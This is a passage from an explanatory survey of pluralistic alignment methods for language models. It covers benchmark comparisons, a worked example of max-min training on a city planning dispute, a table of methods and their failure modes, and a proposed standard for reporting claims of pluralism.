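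Some of the reference data for these tests was not collected from people. Both studies take their lists of values from ValuePrism, the model-written dataset that Fu and colleagues also used. Both also score distributional pluralism partly on moral dilemmas, where the target is certainty if the dilemma is clear and an even split if it is ambiguous. A model that matched people's actual 70/30 split on an ambiguous dilemma would therefore lose points.

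Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replaced the community models with personas that a model invents for each question, such as a public health official or a worried relative. On VITAL, their system had the lowest distance on the distributional questions for all seven models they tested, and it led on steering for nearly all of them. Its coverage of values was less consistent, falling below that of the unmodified model for Gemma 7B (30.2% compared with 38.6%) and ChatGPT (21.1% compared with 26.7%).

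Zhong and colleagues didn't include the one-sentence prompt among their baselines. Their scores for the unmodified models are identical to those of Shetty and colleagues, so the results should be comparable. The prompt had higher coverage than the system for four of the seven models, so the system's advantage on distributions doesn't carry over reliably to Overton pluralism.

VITAL is still used, for example in *VISPA* (2026), which also evaluates a new system on all three targets. But it uses different questions and formats for the targets, so a system could do well on all of them without both covering the range of views and matching their shares on any one question.

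### One answer for people who disagree

Some methods respond to disagreement by looking for one answer that serves everybody. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues' model, described in the first section, writes statements that a divided group will approve of. Wu and Bodhwani also cite a collective constitution, in which developers use public input to write the principles that a model should follow, and MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues. Max-min training replaces the average reward with the reward of the worst-served group. If $r_g(y)$ is the value of answer $y$ to group $g$, the aim, apart from the usual penalty, is

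$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r_g(y).$$

Suppose the residents value replies for the three positions as follows:

| Residents | Reply for A | Reply for B | Reply for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold A (50%) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hold B (30%) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hold C (20%) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Worst-served group | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Training on the average favours A, which is worthless to a fifth of the city. Max-min training favours B, whose average value is only 0.02 lower. A model trained to find broad agreement would probably select B too. B is a sensible choice if the city has to adopt one plan, and the residents who hold C have good reason to prefer a method that doesn't let the majority outvote them every time.

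But a model that always argues for B covers one of the three positions, and its distance from the residents' opinions is 0.7. The minimum ignores group sizes, so the objective does not reward matching the groups' shares, and the model's answer would be the same whether 2% or 70% of residents held C.

Max-min training can even produce varied answers in the wrong proportions. Suppose the compromise is worth only 0.3 to the residents who hold A or C. The best policy is then to argue for A in half the replies and for C in the other half, which gives every group an expected value of 0.5. The model would never argue for B, although 30% of residents hold it, and would argue for C more than twice as often as residents do.

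The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose the residents who hold B and C form a single group. With the values in the table, the best policy is then to argue for A in 32% of replies and for B in 68%. This reduces the value to people who hold C from 0.6 to 0.41, so merging them with a larger group weakens the protection they were meant to get.

Neither method rules out Overton pluralism. If every group valued a list of all three positions at 0.7, max-min training would favour the list. A consensus statement can also mention objections, and training will encourage this when it increases approval. But if including a view lowers approval overall, that view will tend to be left out, even if many people hold it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting any change in coverage or in the match with people's shares alongside the benefit to the group.

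Data about agreement can also help to measure disagreement if researchers keep each person's opinion. Tessler and colleagues (2024) continued the work on consensus statements with a model that learned to reconcile people's opinions, and Spectrum Tuning tests other models on individual opinions from their data. The instruction-tuned models reproduced these opinions less accurately than the pretrained models did, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers of 0.24 to 0.44, compared with 0.13 to 0.16.

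### Matching methods to tests

The table lists the main families of methods in this field and one way each can fail. "None directly" means a method was not designed for any of the three targets, though it may still be useful.

| Method | What it optimizes | Target it serves | Target it can fail | Test that would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model and reinforcement learning | One score for everyone | None directly | Distributional | Compare repeated replies with a survey |
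| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Match with vote shares on pairs of answers | Distributional, for pairs | Distributional, for first choices | Ask people for their first choice among all the answers |
| DivPO | Good answers that the model rarely gives | None directly | Distributional | Compare the shares of each answer with a survey |
| Verbalized Sampling | Nothing; the prompt asks for several answers with probabilities | None directly | Distributional | Compare the stated probabilities with a survey |
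| Spectrum Tuning | Probability of the outputs people gave | Steerable and distributional | Overton | Count the supported views in one reply |
| Training on survey answers | Match with a population's shares | Distributional | Steerable | Measure the distance from each group, including groups left out of training |
| Personas and value profiles | Nothing, if only the prompt changes | Steerable | Distributional | Compare the spread within each persona with the spread within its group |
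| Overton reinforcement learning | Coverage of a list of views | Overton | Distributional | Ask for one position many times and compare the shares with a survey |
| Modular Pluralism | Fit of each component to its community's texts | All three, in separate modes | Overton | Check which views in the comments are missing from the summary |
| Consensus statements | Approval across a group | None directly | Overton | Compare the statement with the opinions that members wrote |
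| Max-min training | Value to the worst-served group | None directly | Distributional | Change the sizes of the groups and see whether the answers change |

These failures are possible but not inevitable. Fu and colleagues, for example, trained their models for Overton coverage and tested coverage and answer quality, so their main results do not show how the models would do on the other two targets.

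### What a claim of pluralism should report

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard that would make such gaps visible. A report should state the target, the population and how researchers sampled it, how they collected people's judgements and the answers people could choose from, how they obtained the model's answers, and which metric tests the claim. For the street question, a hypothetical report might contain the following:

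| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Distributional pluralism, with one position per reply |
| Population | Adult residents of the city, represented by a random sample of 1,000 |
| Human judgements | Each resident chose A, B or C in June, after interviews with other residents had produced the three options |
| Model answers | 1,000 replies in separate chats at a temperature of 1, with no group named; a classifier sorted them by position, and two people checked 200 |
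| Metric | Total variation distance of 0.08, where chance alone would give about 0.02 |

The figure for chance is the average distance that sampling error would produce if the model's true shares matched the residents' exactly. It would rise to about 0.04 for a subgroup of 200 respondents. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask that any report making claims about subgroups include the number of respondents and the uncertainty.

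This report would support a claim about how opinion in the city was divided in June, but not a claim about a subgroup or another target. It also wouldn't show that the arguments in the replies are the residents' own reasons. The moral dilemmas with an assumed even split couldn't support a claim about how opinion is divided in any population, because the report's row for the population would be empty.
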